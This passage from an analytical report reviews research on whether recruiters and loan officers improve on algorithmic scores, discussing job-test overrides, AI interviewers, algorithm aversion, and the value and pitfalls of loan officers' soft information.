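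Both results depend somewhat on how one counts exceptions. In an appendix, Hoffman and colleagues try three other measures. One compares the number of exceptions with what random hiring would produce, and it gives much the same results as the original measure. The other two give a recruiter two points for each green hire, one for each yellow and none for a red, and compare the total with either the best possible score or the score from random hiring. Eleven of the twelve estimates from these three measures are negative, but four, including the positive one, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hoffman and colleagues describe the findings as robust, which is fair for their direction but too generous for their size.

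### Applicants whom recruiters passed over and later hired

These results could arise even if recruiters used their discretion well. A recruiter who happened to get unusually weak green applicants would be right to hire yellows instead, but his hires would still be worse than other recruiters'. Similarly, if a location's recruiters were already excellent judges before the test was introduced, they would gain little from it and would often overrule it with good reason.

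In either case, the yellow applicant the recruiter chose should stay in the job longer than the green applicants he passed over. Firms normally can't check this, but some of the passed-over applicants were hired in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared them with the people hired ahead of them from the same pool.

Greens whom recruiters had passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the true difference could be zero or slightly favour the yellows. The results for reds were clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

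This suggests that recruiters were worst at spotting exceptions among the reds. They may have done little harm when they chose a yellow over a green, but they also showed no sign of finding talent the test had missed. Yellow exceptions were probably much more common than red ones, since the average shares and hiring rates imply that roughly 31% of hires were yellow and only 9% red.

In the appendix, high-exception recruiters' green and yellow hires lasted about as long as other recruiters' hires of the same colour, while their red hires seemed to do worse. If high-exception recruiters had been especially good interviewers, their hires of each colour should have been better than other recruiters'.

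This comparison includes only the passed-over applicants who were later hired, who are not a random sample of everyone passed over. That is less of a problem than it seems, because the recruiter had apparently ranked the yellow or red applicant above all of them, including those hired later. If that ranking was right, the recruiter's first choice should still have done better. The comparison would be unfair if the recruiter learned something new in the meantime, for instance from a second interview, and hired only the people who impressed him.

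The recruiter may also never have passed over the green applicants. A green applicant who had to work out her notice at another firm might have accepted an offer in May and started in June, while a red applicant started at once. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among applicants with the same colour rating, those who started later stayed about as long as those who started immediately, so the wait probably didn't create the difference. But this finding doesn't show that the greens were available in May. If they weren't, the 14% gap shows only that greens outlast reds, and the recruiter made no mistake.

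### Job offers that nobody recorded

The data cover hires but not job offers. If a recruiter offers a job to every green applicant, gets several refusals and then hires a yellow, the hire is recorded as an exception even though he followed the test. Hoffman and colleagues call this a false exception. False exceptions could produce their result without any bad judgement, because where other employers offer better jobs, greens are more likely to refuse offers and workers are more likely to quit.

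Comparing recruiters at the same location removes much of this problem, since they face the same local job market. Recruiters had 18 pools on average, and averaging over them also reduces the effect of one unlucky month. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only the pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which accounted for 84% of hires. In these pools, a one-standard-deviation increase in exceptions was associated with stays 0.11 log points shorter, about twice the main estimate.

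That makes false exceptions a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. A pool with 25 greens and 19 jobs passes the check, but if a third of the greens refuse, the recruiter has to hire some yellows or reds. Some recruiters may also get more refusals than their colleagues at the same location. A recruiter who takes two weeks to return calls will lose good applicants to other employers. If he also describes the job badly, some new hires will be disappointed and leave. His hires would be worse and his exception rate higher, but stopping him from overruling the test wouldn't help much.

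### Differences between recruiters

Nobody assigned exception rates at random, so recruiters who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The study's controls account for differences between locations and in the mix of applicants' colours, but they can't remove lasting differences between recruiters at the same location who see similar colours. For instance, if a call centre answers phones for several companies and one recruiter always hires for the company with the angriest customers, the best green applicants may avoid his vacancies and his hires may quit sooner. Controls for the type of position would capture only part of this.

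The researchers also dropped about a third of applicants because the data didn't identify their recruiter, so the pools may leave out some greens whom a recruiter had turned down. They found no significant relationship between missing recruiter names and how long workers stayed. This is some reassurance about the hires, but it doesn't show how accurate the exception rates are.

An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A firm could randomly choose some recruiters and require them to hire greens before yellows and yellows before reds, then compare their hires with those of the other recruiters. The firm would also have to record job offers.

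### Whether the recruiters wanted something other than long stays

A recruiter might accept that a worker will leave early if she will be very good at the job until then. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues used output per hour, the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour, such as calls answered or tests graded. They had this figure for about a quarter of all hires, 62,427 workers at six of the firms.

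After testing began, recruiters with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, compared with an average of about 8.4. The difference is small and not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely. There is therefore no sign that recruiters were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

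But the measure misses people who left during training, and it records speed rather than quality. The test didn't predict speed: reds completed slightly more tasks per hour than greens, but the difference disappears among workers at the same firm. For these jobs, the colours mostly predicted who would stay. A recruiter who overruled them to find someone polite or accurate would have had a legitimate reason, but neither outcome in the study could show whether the recruiter had succeeded.

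A manager at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always had to fill a certain number of jobs, for instance 20 by the first of March. Many also had targets for short-term retention, such as the share of hires still there after 90 days. A recruiter who is three people short in late February has good reason to take a red applicant who can start on Monday. The model counts this as bias if the firm would rather have waited for a green. But vacancies also cost the firm money, so some exceptions that shortened the average stay may have been worth making. The study doesn't measure how long jobs stayed vacant.

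### Should the firms have stopped recruiters from overruling the test?

A recruiter who made no exceptions would be more than two standard deviations below the average, so predicting her results means relying on data at the edge of the observed range or extrapolating beyond it. She would also still have a lot to decide, because the test can't rank applicants within a colour and someone or something else has to choose among the greens. In an average pool of 260, about 125 applicants were green and the firm hired about 49 people.

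Some exceptions may still have been right even though the average relationship is negative. Suppose a recruiter makes ten exceptions, and three of those workers stay 60 days longer than the green applicants he passed over would have, while seven stay 40 days less. His exceptions shorten stays by 10 days on average, but banning them would also lose the three good hires. The firm would do better to find out what he noticed in those three cases. Some recruiters may also be good at making exceptions even if most are not, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits could hurt the firm in those cases and demoralise managers. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, points out that firms can choose rules between full discretion and none.

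A US Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of the 2015 draft said emphatically that low-skill service employers should rely solely on job tests. No firm in the study did that, so the results can't show what would have happened if one had.

Some of the draft's figures are also still in circulation. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), the National Bureau of Economic Research's description of the draft, reports that testing lengthened stays by about 15% and that greens who had been passed over stayed about 8% longer than yellows hired as exceptions. In the 2017 revision, the first figure rose to just over 25% and the second fell to about 4%. The revision therefore strengthened the case for using the test but weakened the evidence that recruiters were wrong to prefer particular yellows. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final paper by Hoffman and colleagues in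 2018.

The result is most relevant to firms that hire in the same way. These workers did one simple task on their own, so recruiters had little reason to consider how someone would fit into a team. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had fewer chances to discover that an interview question they relied on didn't predict performance. They also had no working relationship with the new employee that might have made their preferences useful. By contrast, a restaurant owner who hires her own cooks sees how they perform every evening. She may learn from her hiring mistakes, and she can reasonably prefer a lower-scored cook with whom she works well.

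## Do recruiters improve on an algorithm in other hiring settings?

Most evidence from other kinds of hiring points the same way as the job-test study, but little of it tests overrides. In the oldest research, people and formulas make separate predictions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which experts and formulas used the same data about the same people, such as test scores and interview ratings. The experts weighed the data in their heads, while the formulas gave each item a fixed weight. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance, and the experts' correlated 0.28. At those levels, the formulas would pick the better of two random applicants about 65% of the time, compared with about 59% for the experts.

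Because the recruiters and the algorithm had the same data, the comparison leaves out anything that only a recruiter knows. But it suggests that an interviewer could record her impression as a rating and let a formula combine it with the test score. The firm would then use what she learned without relying on her to decide how much it should count.

In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' grades using the other students' earlier grades and background. For some predictions, they also held an unstructured interview, which has no fixed questions. The interviews made their predictions worse. Some interviewees secretly answered according to a random rule, and the interviewers formed impressions of them just as confidently.

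So an interview can do harm by distracting people from better evidence. However, the interviewers were students, not recruiters, and earlier grades predict later ones unusually well. A manager who asks an engineer why a project failed may learn something that isn't in any file. Neither study shows whether that would justify overruling a score.

### Screening résumés for skilled jobs

Cowgill's field experiment, part of the résumé-screening study discussed earlier, comes closer to testing overrides. A firm hiring for white-collar jobs trained an algorithm on its past applicants. When the algorithm approved a new candidate, a lottery determined whether the candidate went straight to an interview or a human screener judged the résumé first, as usual. The firm therefore interviewed some people its screeners would have rejected, which gave it evidence that high-side overrides normally prevent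 a firm from collecting.

The algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mostly from unconventional applicants, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite college, whom screeners had judged inconsistently in the past. People still conducted the interviews and made the offers. The result applies to screeners who saw only a résumé and so had little private information that could have justified a rejection.

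An algorithm that learns only from past hires can overlook unfamiliar candidates too. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied professional-services recruitment at a Fortune 500 firm, which rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs alone. They compared several algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The standard kind, supervised learning, uses data on people the firm has interviewed before to pick the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The researchers' own algorithm adds a bonus for applicants about whom the firm knows little.

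Suppose the firm has interviewed 200 economics graduates and hired 20% of them, and has interviewed 10 music graduates and hired one. The standard algorithm prefers the economists. The exploring algorithm might rank each group by its hiring rate plus twice the standard error, a measure of how uncertain that rate is:

economists: 20% + 5.7% = 25.7%

musicians: 10% + 19.0% = 29.0%.

The algorithm therefore recommends some musicians. If the firm interviews 20 more and hires two, the estimate for musicians stays at 10% but the bonus shrinks to 11 points, so the algorithm goes back to recommending economists. If the firm hires seven of the 20, the musicians' rate rises to 27%, and the firm has found good applicants it would otherwise have kept rejecting. Retraining the standard algorithm wouldn't necessarily help, because it may never recommend enough musicians for the firm to learn how many are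 worth hiring.

Li and colleagues ran the algorithms on the firm's past applications. In these simulations, the exploring algorithm's picks would have been hired at a higher rate than the applicants the recruiters chose to interview. Standard algorithms also beat the recruiters on this measure, though they chose a less diverse group. The researchers had to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, partly by comparing lenient and strict screeners. Hiring also depends on the interviewers' judgment, so if they overrate applicants who talk confidently, an algorithm can improve its results by selecting more of those applicants.

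The study suggests that overrides can be useful even when the recruiter has no special insight. When she picks an unusual candidate against the score, the firm learns about a type of person on whom its model has little data. That can make the override worthwhile even if this hire is likely to be slightly worse. But the firm benefits only if it records the result and updates the model, and it might learn just as much by choosing unusual candidates at random.

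### Recruiters who knew how accurate their AI was

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua avoided the problem of missing outcomes by building job applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each and select everyone whose maths was good enough for a software engineering job. They earned about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He told them to ignore everything except maths ability, so no other goal could explain an apparent mistake.

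Each recruiter was randomly assigned a near-perfect AI, one right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters reviewed four applications alone and then eight more with their AI, if they had one, learning after each application whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

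The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters who had none.

| AI the recruiter had | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter's decisions | Share of recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

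Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI did worse than those with the 75% AI because they trusted it and stopped paying attention. His evidence that they did worse is weak. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance. He found a clearer gap only on a ten-point scale that also counts confidence, running from wrong and extremely confident to right and extremely confident, and even that gap is of borderline statistical significance.

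The evidence on effort is stronger, since recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with none, so the weaker AI seems to have increased effort rather than the better AI reducing it. There was no clear difference in how many parts of an application recruiters opened.

A formal model in the paper shows why more accurate advice could lead to worse decisions. In the model, checking an application takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose a recruiter makes that effort only if it raises her accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI is 75% accurate, checking adds 25 points, so she checks every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is 85% accurate, checking would add only 15 points, so she follows the AI and gets 15% of applicants wrong.

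In the experiment, however, recruiters who checked applications without AI got 28% of applicants wrong, which undermines the paper's suggestion that a firm might do better with a less accurate AI. Following the AI that was 85% accurate every time would have been about ten points more accurate than any group of recruiters who had an imperfect AI. Recruiters who used that AI must therefore have added about ten more mistakes per 100 applications than they corrected.

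Even when told that the AI was over 99% accurate, recruiters rejected 15% of its recommendations, and almost all of those overrides were wrong. This is an example of algorithm aversion, or giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. In Dell'Acqua's model, algorithm aversion improves decisions because a recruiter who distrusts the AI checks more applications, but this again assumes that checking always gives the right answer.

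Recruiters with the 75% AI did about as well as the AI alone, so their overrides neither helped nor hurt much on balance. The 53% agreement rate in the table is puzzling, because if the recruiters' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time without looking at its recommendations. The accuracy figures are therefore a safer guide than the agreement rate.

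Experience helped mainly with the weaker AI, which raised accuracy by about three percentage points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced in hiring and hardly at all among the rest. The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points among experienced recruiters and 17 among the others. The experienced recruiters may have had useful skills, but they apparently gained less because they trusted their own judgement more, even when the AI was more accurate.

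### Using AI to conduct or assess interviews

Recruiters should have a better chance of beating an algorithm after an interview, since they can ask about things that aren't on the résumé. Three recent field experiments used AI at the interview stage. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied hiring for customer-service jobs. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, studied hiring for a junior software job. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had both AI and recruiters assess applicants for programming, web design and content-writing jobs.

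| Study | Who gathered the information | Who decided | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabarian and Henkel | An AI voice agent or a human interviewer | Human recruiters, in every group | Job offers, job starts and staying 30 days |
| Aka and colleagues | An AI interviewer in one group; résumés, with a score, in the other | Recruiters chose finalists in both groups, and human interviewers made the final decision | Passing the final interview; finding a new job within five months |
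| Avery and colleagues | A platform that recorded answers to set questions | The comparison involved no hiring decision: the AI and the recruiters each scored the same answers | New job, employment and seniority a year later |

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, a recruiting firm received 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level postings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) explains that the main results compare the 53,660 applications that the researchers randomly assigned to an AI or a human interviewer. Another group of applicants could choose their interviewer, and 80% picked the AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

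Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Because the last two increases are nearly equal, about the same share of new workers should have stayed in both groups. Chicago Booth also reports that new workers from the AI group were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure presumably comes from a different sample. By either measure, the extra hires don't seem to have been worse.

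In both groups, recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test and then decided whom to hire. The experiment therefore tests who should conduct the interview, not whether recruiters should overrule a score. But it weakens one argument for giving recruiters the last word, that they must talk to applicants themselves to pick up soft information. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more consistent across applicants, and they link this to collecting more information relevant to hiring. A recruiter who forgets to ask about night shifts, for example, can't use that information to supplement the test score.

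eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes after AI interviews as after human ones.

The junior software experiment had about 37,000 applicants but only 70 finalists, 35 from each group. Interviewers who didn't know which group a finalist came from passed 54% of those from the AI group and 34% of the others. That is 19 people against 12, a difference small enough that it could be luck. The paper reports the 20-point gap as significant at the 5% level, but with a standard error of 12 points, it is significant only at the 10% level. When Aka and colleagues adjust for differences between the finalists, the estimate rises to 26 points and becomes clearly significant. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company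 that sells the AI interviewer and advertised the job.

The interview may also have produced better finalists partly by removing people who weren't very interested, so better finalists don't necessarily mean that the AI was a better judge. Only 24% of the applicants the AI invited completed the interview, which could take up to 45 minutes, and those who dropped out were less likely to find new jobs later.

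Recruiters may choose well among candidates the AI has already approved when they have a detailed interview to work from. After the AI had passed 286 people, recruiters used its reports, recordings and transcripts to choose 35 finalists. Between 35% and 40% of these finalists reported a new job within five months, depending on how the researchers calculate it, compared with 23% of everyone the AI had passed. In the résumé group, the finalists did no better than other applicants with the top résumé score. The sample of 35 AI-interviewed finalists is too small to be sure that recruiters chose well. Choosing among approved candidates, like choosing among green applicants in the job-test study, doesn't require recruiters to override the algorithm.

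Avery and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of human and AI judgement. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to recorded interviews and scored them. A commercial AI tool scored the same interviews on the same criteria, using only the transcripts. The tool scored 1,019 applicants, and the researchers later found about 80% of them on LinkedIn.

About 44% of the applicants the researchers could locate had a new job or role a year later. When they used both scores to predict this, a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI score went with a 6.8-point higher chance of a new job, compared with only 0.9 points for the recruiter's score. The recruiter's score therefore added almost nothing once the AI score was known. A manager who disagrees with a score faces a similar question, since she has to judge whether her opinion adds anything to it. The score from a separate tool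 that read résumés was more informative than the recruiter's, at about five points.

The gap between the recruiters and the AI is less certain than the paper suggests. It is significant only at the 10% level, as is the gap in predicting whether unemployed applicants found work. The AI was more clearly ahead at predicting who held a senior position, but the researchers hadn't planned that test, and a senior title a year later may mostly reflect the applicant's earlier career.

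Getting a new job also doesn't necessarily mean that someone does good work. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used this interview platform, so other employers may have relied on the same AI tool when they hired some of these people. In that case, a high score would predict who gets a new job partly because it helps them get hired.

The recruiters' scores show signs of weak judgement. Their ratings of the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their ratings of later answers, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, and the later ratings added little to their predictions, so they may have made up their minds early. Scores they gave later in the day also predicted new jobs less well. But the recruiters were paid a fixed wage to rate recordings and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the study shows little about what a manager can learn in a conversation she controls.

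Only 40% of applicants completed interviews recorded this way, compared with 68% of those whom Avery and colleagues invited to a live online interview. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out of the recorded interviews, so a firm could score applicants more accurately and still have worse ones to choose from.

### Does the job-test result apply to complex work?

Recruiters probably don't improve on an algorithm when they screen résumés for skilled jobs. The recruiters in Cowgill's and Dell'Acqua's studies saw only an application, and the people they rejected against an algorithm's advice were often good candidates. There is much less reason to think the same of managers making a final choice after several interviews. No experiment in this report gave managers a score, let them interview applicants and overrule the score, and then measured how well their hires did the job.

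A score may be less useful for complex jobs. The call-centre firms had data on many thousands of people doing nearly the same job, while a company that hires six product managers a year has little data to train a model. Length of stay is also a poor measure of how well a product manager performs, and a firm may struggle to agree on a better one.

But the same conditions make it hard for the manager who hires them to become a good judge. She makes six hires a year and needs perhaps two years to tell how each has turned out, so she gets few chances to discover that her hunches are wrong. Long experience may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

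## What can a loan officer know that a credit score misses?

A loan officer can find out why a figure in an applicant's file looks bad. Suppose a café's deposits fall from $30,000 in February to $12,000 in March, and 20% of businesses with such a drop default. That is above the 13.8% break-even rate in the earlier example, so a lender relying on the score alone would reject the application. The officer phones the owner, who says that a burst pipe closed the café for three weeks. The owner sends the plumber's invoice, and April's deposits are back to $29,500.

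If three in ten of these businesses have drops with a temporary cause, they might default 6% of the time and the others 26%, which averages 20%. With the earlier payoffs, the bank earns an average of $452 on a loan to the café and loses an average of $708 on a loan to one of the others. The score was accurate for the group, but the file contained nothing that distinguished the café from the others.

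*Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) describes how loan officers at a US credit union (a lender owned by its customers) look beyond credit scores. The credit union's guidelines recommend rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or debt payments above 45% of income, but officers can approve them anyway. One officer wanted to know whether a temporary job loss or a health problem had caused the low score. Officers also looked for borrowers who admitted their past mistakes instead of blaming their previous bank. Officers can't verify remorse with a document, as they can verify an illness with a hospital bill, and borrowers whom several lenders have turned down may have learned what to say.

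### How officers learn about borrowers

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese lender that made small business loans averaging about $8,000. The lender sent staff to each business to collect accounts and photograph the premises and stock. Its system then randomly assigned the application to a loan officer at headquarters, who could phone the owner, relatives or co-workers. Officers told Liu they made such calls for about half of applicants.

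The loan officers typically called when they saw something unusual in the cash flows. In Liu's simple model, a call takes time, so it is worth making only if the answer could change the decision. Asking about the café's bad March could move the estimate of its default risk from 20% to either 6% or 26%, while asking about an ordinary month would probably change nothing.

The same officers overreacted to bad figures when they set loan sizes. Liu counted a borrower as having a conspicuous bad figure if at least one accounting entry was among the worst 5% for all borrowers. This was true of 28.1% of those who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, about 28 defaulters and 142 good borrowers would have such a figure, so about five in six of them would still repay. A bad figure was a good reason to phone the borrower, but officers cut these loans by more than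 the risk justified.

Officers also learn about borrowers by dealing with them for years. At the credit union, staff had recorded more personal detail about longer-standing customers. Being nearby helps too, since an officer who walks past the café can see whether it is busy. *The Choice between Arm's-Length and Relationship Debt* (Agarwal and Hauswald, 2008) compared similar loans made online and in person. Relationship lending relied mainly on soft information, while lending at a distance relied on public hard information.

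In later work, they found that lenders were less able to gather private information about firms farther away. Firms close to the lender also paid higher interest rates, other things being equal. A rival bank doesn't know what the café's own bank knows, so it may not offer the café a better deal. The bank can therefore profit from the officer's knowledge without making the loan cheaper for the borrower.

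### Why the information loses value as it moves up the bank

According to Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, the meaning of hard information doesn't depend on who collected it. March deposits of $12,000 mean the same to the branch and to head office. But if an officer reports that an owner is reliable, head office needs to know how often that officer says so, because one officer may write it about every customer and another about one in ten.

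Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, argues that a loan officer will make fewer visits to borrowers if she expects head office to reject loans because it can't check her impressions. An afternoon spent at a café applying for a loan would then be wasted. A bank that takes away her authority may therefore lose the information as well as her decision. A large hierarchy works better when she can document what she finds, because she can use a strong file to win money that would otherwise have gone to another branch.

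Lending to small businesses fell sharply after large banks bought small banks, which fits Stein's theory. The decline doesn't prove the theory, because a large bank might drop small customers simply to cut costs.

Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a bank that used credit scores but also added soft information at several stages of the decision. Firms that applied at branches far from the office with final authority received less credit than firms with the same score at closer branches. This suggests that the people approving the loans gave less weight to reports from distant branches, although the firms there may also have differed in ways the score didn't capture.

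Until 2005, the credit union's central administration made lending decisions, based mainly on credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. The credit union then let loan officers decide and asked them to write down their reasons whenever they departed from the guidelines. Other employees began using the same system to record their conversations with customers, which officers could then read. But Campbell and colleagues found that officers made better use of their own notes than of notes by other staff, which suggests that some of the meaning was lost even between colleagues.

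### Does soft information predict repayment?

Most of the evidence suggests that what loan officers learn beyond the recorded data helps predict repayment, though often by less than people who favour discretion might expect. Liu trained a model to imitate each Chinese loan officer's decisions from the recorded data. If the model expected an officer to lend 50,000 yuan and she lent 70,000, the extra 20,000 presumably reflected something she had seen in photographs or heard on the phone. These differences strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Some of the differences would have come from whims and errors, but their link with repayment suggests that the officers had also learned something real.

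The officers were much worse at using the recorded data. Liu built a second model to predict repayment and simulated giving the largest loans to the safest borrowers, keeping the same set of loan sizes within each month. This would have raised the lender's profit by an estimated 38% or more. In the model, 147 variables were useful for predicting repayment, while each officer used between 25 and 56. An officer can therefore learn something valuable on the phone and still make a poor decision by misjudging the rest of the file. Liu's results support using the model to assess the recorded data and having the officer adjust its result only for what she learns on the call.

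*Screening Peers Softly* (Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues, 2016) studied people who lent money to strangers through a peer-to-peer market. The lenders saw each borrower's broad credit category and other financial information, but not the exact credit score. They still predicted default 45% more accurately than the exact score did, though their advantage doesn't all come from soft information, because they had the other financial information too. They achieved 87% of the predictive power of a statistical model that used all the standard financial data. The study is therefore weak evidence for overruling a good model, and it tested the combined opinion of many lenders instead of one officer's judgement.

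Its finding about weaker borrowers is more relevant to overrides. Soft or unusual information mattered relatively more for them, and an officer would need a low-side override to approve them despite their low scores.

Campbell and colleagues measured soft information by calculating the share of words in staff notes that came from a list including "family", "job" and "I think". They used notes from the 45 days before each of 49,680 loans made between 2005 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with 2.6 fewer charge-offs (loans written off as losses) per 1,000 loans, a reduction of about 12% from the average of 22. A similar increase in the credit score was associated with a reduction of about 17%. The notes were much less useful for predicting missed payments and other delinquencies at the credit union, for which the reductions were 3% for the word share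 and 19% for the credit score.

Word counts are a crude measure because the list mixes good signs with bad ones, as Minnis pointed out when commenting on the research at a conference. "Degree" and "happy" count the same as "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", so the count shows roughly how much personal detail the staff recorded, but not whether it favoured the borrower. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers' rejections were right.

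### Discretion is not the same as soft information

The largest of these studies, *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012), examined more than a million loan applications at German savings banks. Loan officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers and those of medium credit quality. The loans they approved this way showed no clear difference in repayment from other loans.

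Whether equal repayment means the officers knew nothing useful depends on what the score had predicted. If it had predicted more defaults among these borrowers than among the others, either the officers chose well or the score was too harsh, as in the earlier example of the 100 low-scoring applicants. If it had predicted the same rate for both groups, the officers' discretion added loans without improving on the score's predictions. In both cases, equal repayment counts against the fear that officers mostly use discretion to approve bad loans.

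Steffen and colleagues also found that much of this discretion rested on hard information. Officers used soft information mainly for customers without a credit history, such as young people. For customers with a history, they mainly used hard information, such as how heavily someone drew on a credit line, which a bank could add to its model.

Officers can also use discretion to charge more. *Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) found that discretion played only a minor part in decisions to grant loans but was widely used in pricing them. It mattered most for small, unsecured loans to small firms about which little is publicly known, which fits the idea that officers were using private knowledge. But it also mattered more when the firm was far from the lender, where an officer should know less, and when the bank operated in a concentrated market, where a firm may pay more because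 it has few other banks to turn to. Over time, discretion became less important for small loans to little-known small firms, as one would expect if better information technology was replacing it.

### When officers misread what they know

In the credit union's records, loans with more soft information usually performed better, but in some situations they performed worse. The table shows how charge-offs changed when the share of soft words in the notes rose by one standard deviation. The average was 22 charge-offs per 1,000 loans.

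| Loans | Change in charge-offs per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| All loans | −2.6 |
| Approved after 4 pm on Friday or on Saturday | +8.0 |
| Approved by an officer who had worked in sales | +6.7 |
| Approved by a male officer for a male borrower | +8.4 |

When an officer was unusually busy, more soft information was also associated with more delinquencies. Campbell and colleagues conclude that tired or distracted officers misread the notes, that former salespeople pay too much attention to good news, and that male officers trust other men too readily. They found no such effect when both officer and borrower were women. Experience at the credit union reduced errors from distraction, but not those linked to a sales background or shared gender.

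These officers had no obvious financial reason to approve bad loans. They received a salary, plus a bonus for building relationships and explaining their decisions well, and the credit union didn't penalise them for defaults. So an officer can misuse soft information even when nobody pays her to make more loans. But a bonus for good explanations might encourage her to write more about a weak applicant, in which case a long personal story could suggest that the loan was hard to justify.

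The Friday result may instead reflect differences between borrowers, since someone who needs a loan by Friday evening may be in more trouble than someone who can wait until Monday. Campbell and colleagues found no systematic differences in the recorded traits of borrowers at these times, and no similar effect after 4 pm on other weekdays. Those checks help, but the Friday borrowers could still have been in more trouble in ways the recorded traits don't show. The results also generally held among call-centre loans, which reached officers at random, although that sample was much smaller. The charge-off figures are more convincing than the delinquency figures, because the researchers identified delinquencies by searching the same staff notes for phrases such as "past due".

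Officers used hard information, such as credit scores and debt ratios, about as well on Friday evening as at other times. A bank could therefore let officers keep their discretion but ask them to get a second opinion or wait overnight when their reason for overriding a score is an impression.

### What happens to the score when officers stop collecting it

In the earlier example of the officer who visited shops, a model trained on her loans underestimated the risk of similar applicants she had turned away. A score that has worked well for years can also start to underestimate risk if the bank stops using officers to screen out the riskiest applicants, even if the applicants and the scoring method stay the same.

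Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found that a default model fitted to earlier US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) underpredicted defaults on later ones. Lenders had increasingly sold these loans to investors who saw only the credit score and a few other recorded facts, so they had little reason to collect any other information.

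Falling house prices also caused defaults in those years and would have made many older models look too optimistic. The stronger evidence is that the model underpredicted defaults particularly among borrowers for whom soft information was most valuable. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, by Agarwal and Ben-David, reports a similar failure at a bank that began paying officers by loan volume. After the change, a default model lost its predictive power, although approved borrowers looked the same on paper as before.

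A bank that plans to remove its loan officers shouldn't assume that its credit score will work as well without them. It could first lend to a random sample of applicants without interviewing them, then compare the extra losses with the savings on interviews, which might be larger.

### Which soft information can a model learn to use?

A model can take over an officer's knowledge when the same information is regularly recorded. Officers used to visit a shop to judge whether trade was good, but daily card sales now show this better than an afternoon's visit. If a shop owner pays her suppliers electronically, her bank can also see whether she pays them on time. It is less certain that a model could take over the interpretation of the Chinese lender's photographs. Liu classed them as soft information because officers interpreted them differently, but software could count the stock on the shelves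 the same way for every applicant.

Staff notes are harder to turn into data that a score can use. A simple word count treats "overwhelmed by orders" and "overwhelmed by debt" alike. A language model can tell them apart, but it can't recover what the officer never wrote down, and it may repeat her mistake if she misjudged the customer.

The bank could also ask officers to rate each borrower after a phone call and feed the ratings into its model, though it would still need someone to make the calls. Interview ratings are used similarly in hiring, where formulas combined the evidence better than experts did. Liu objects that two officers may interpret the same conversation differently, so their ratings aren't comparable. The bank could partly correct for this if each officer rated enough borrowers, for example by learning that one officer's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's 6.

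Scoring models handle rare events poorly. A bank may lend to only two businesses a year that have had a burst pipe, too few for a model to learn how such businesses repay. A model could learn from broader categories, such as "temporary closure with proof", but someone has to notice that a café with a burst pipe belongs in one, usually by asking a question that wasn't on the application form.

### When an officer is right to depart from the score

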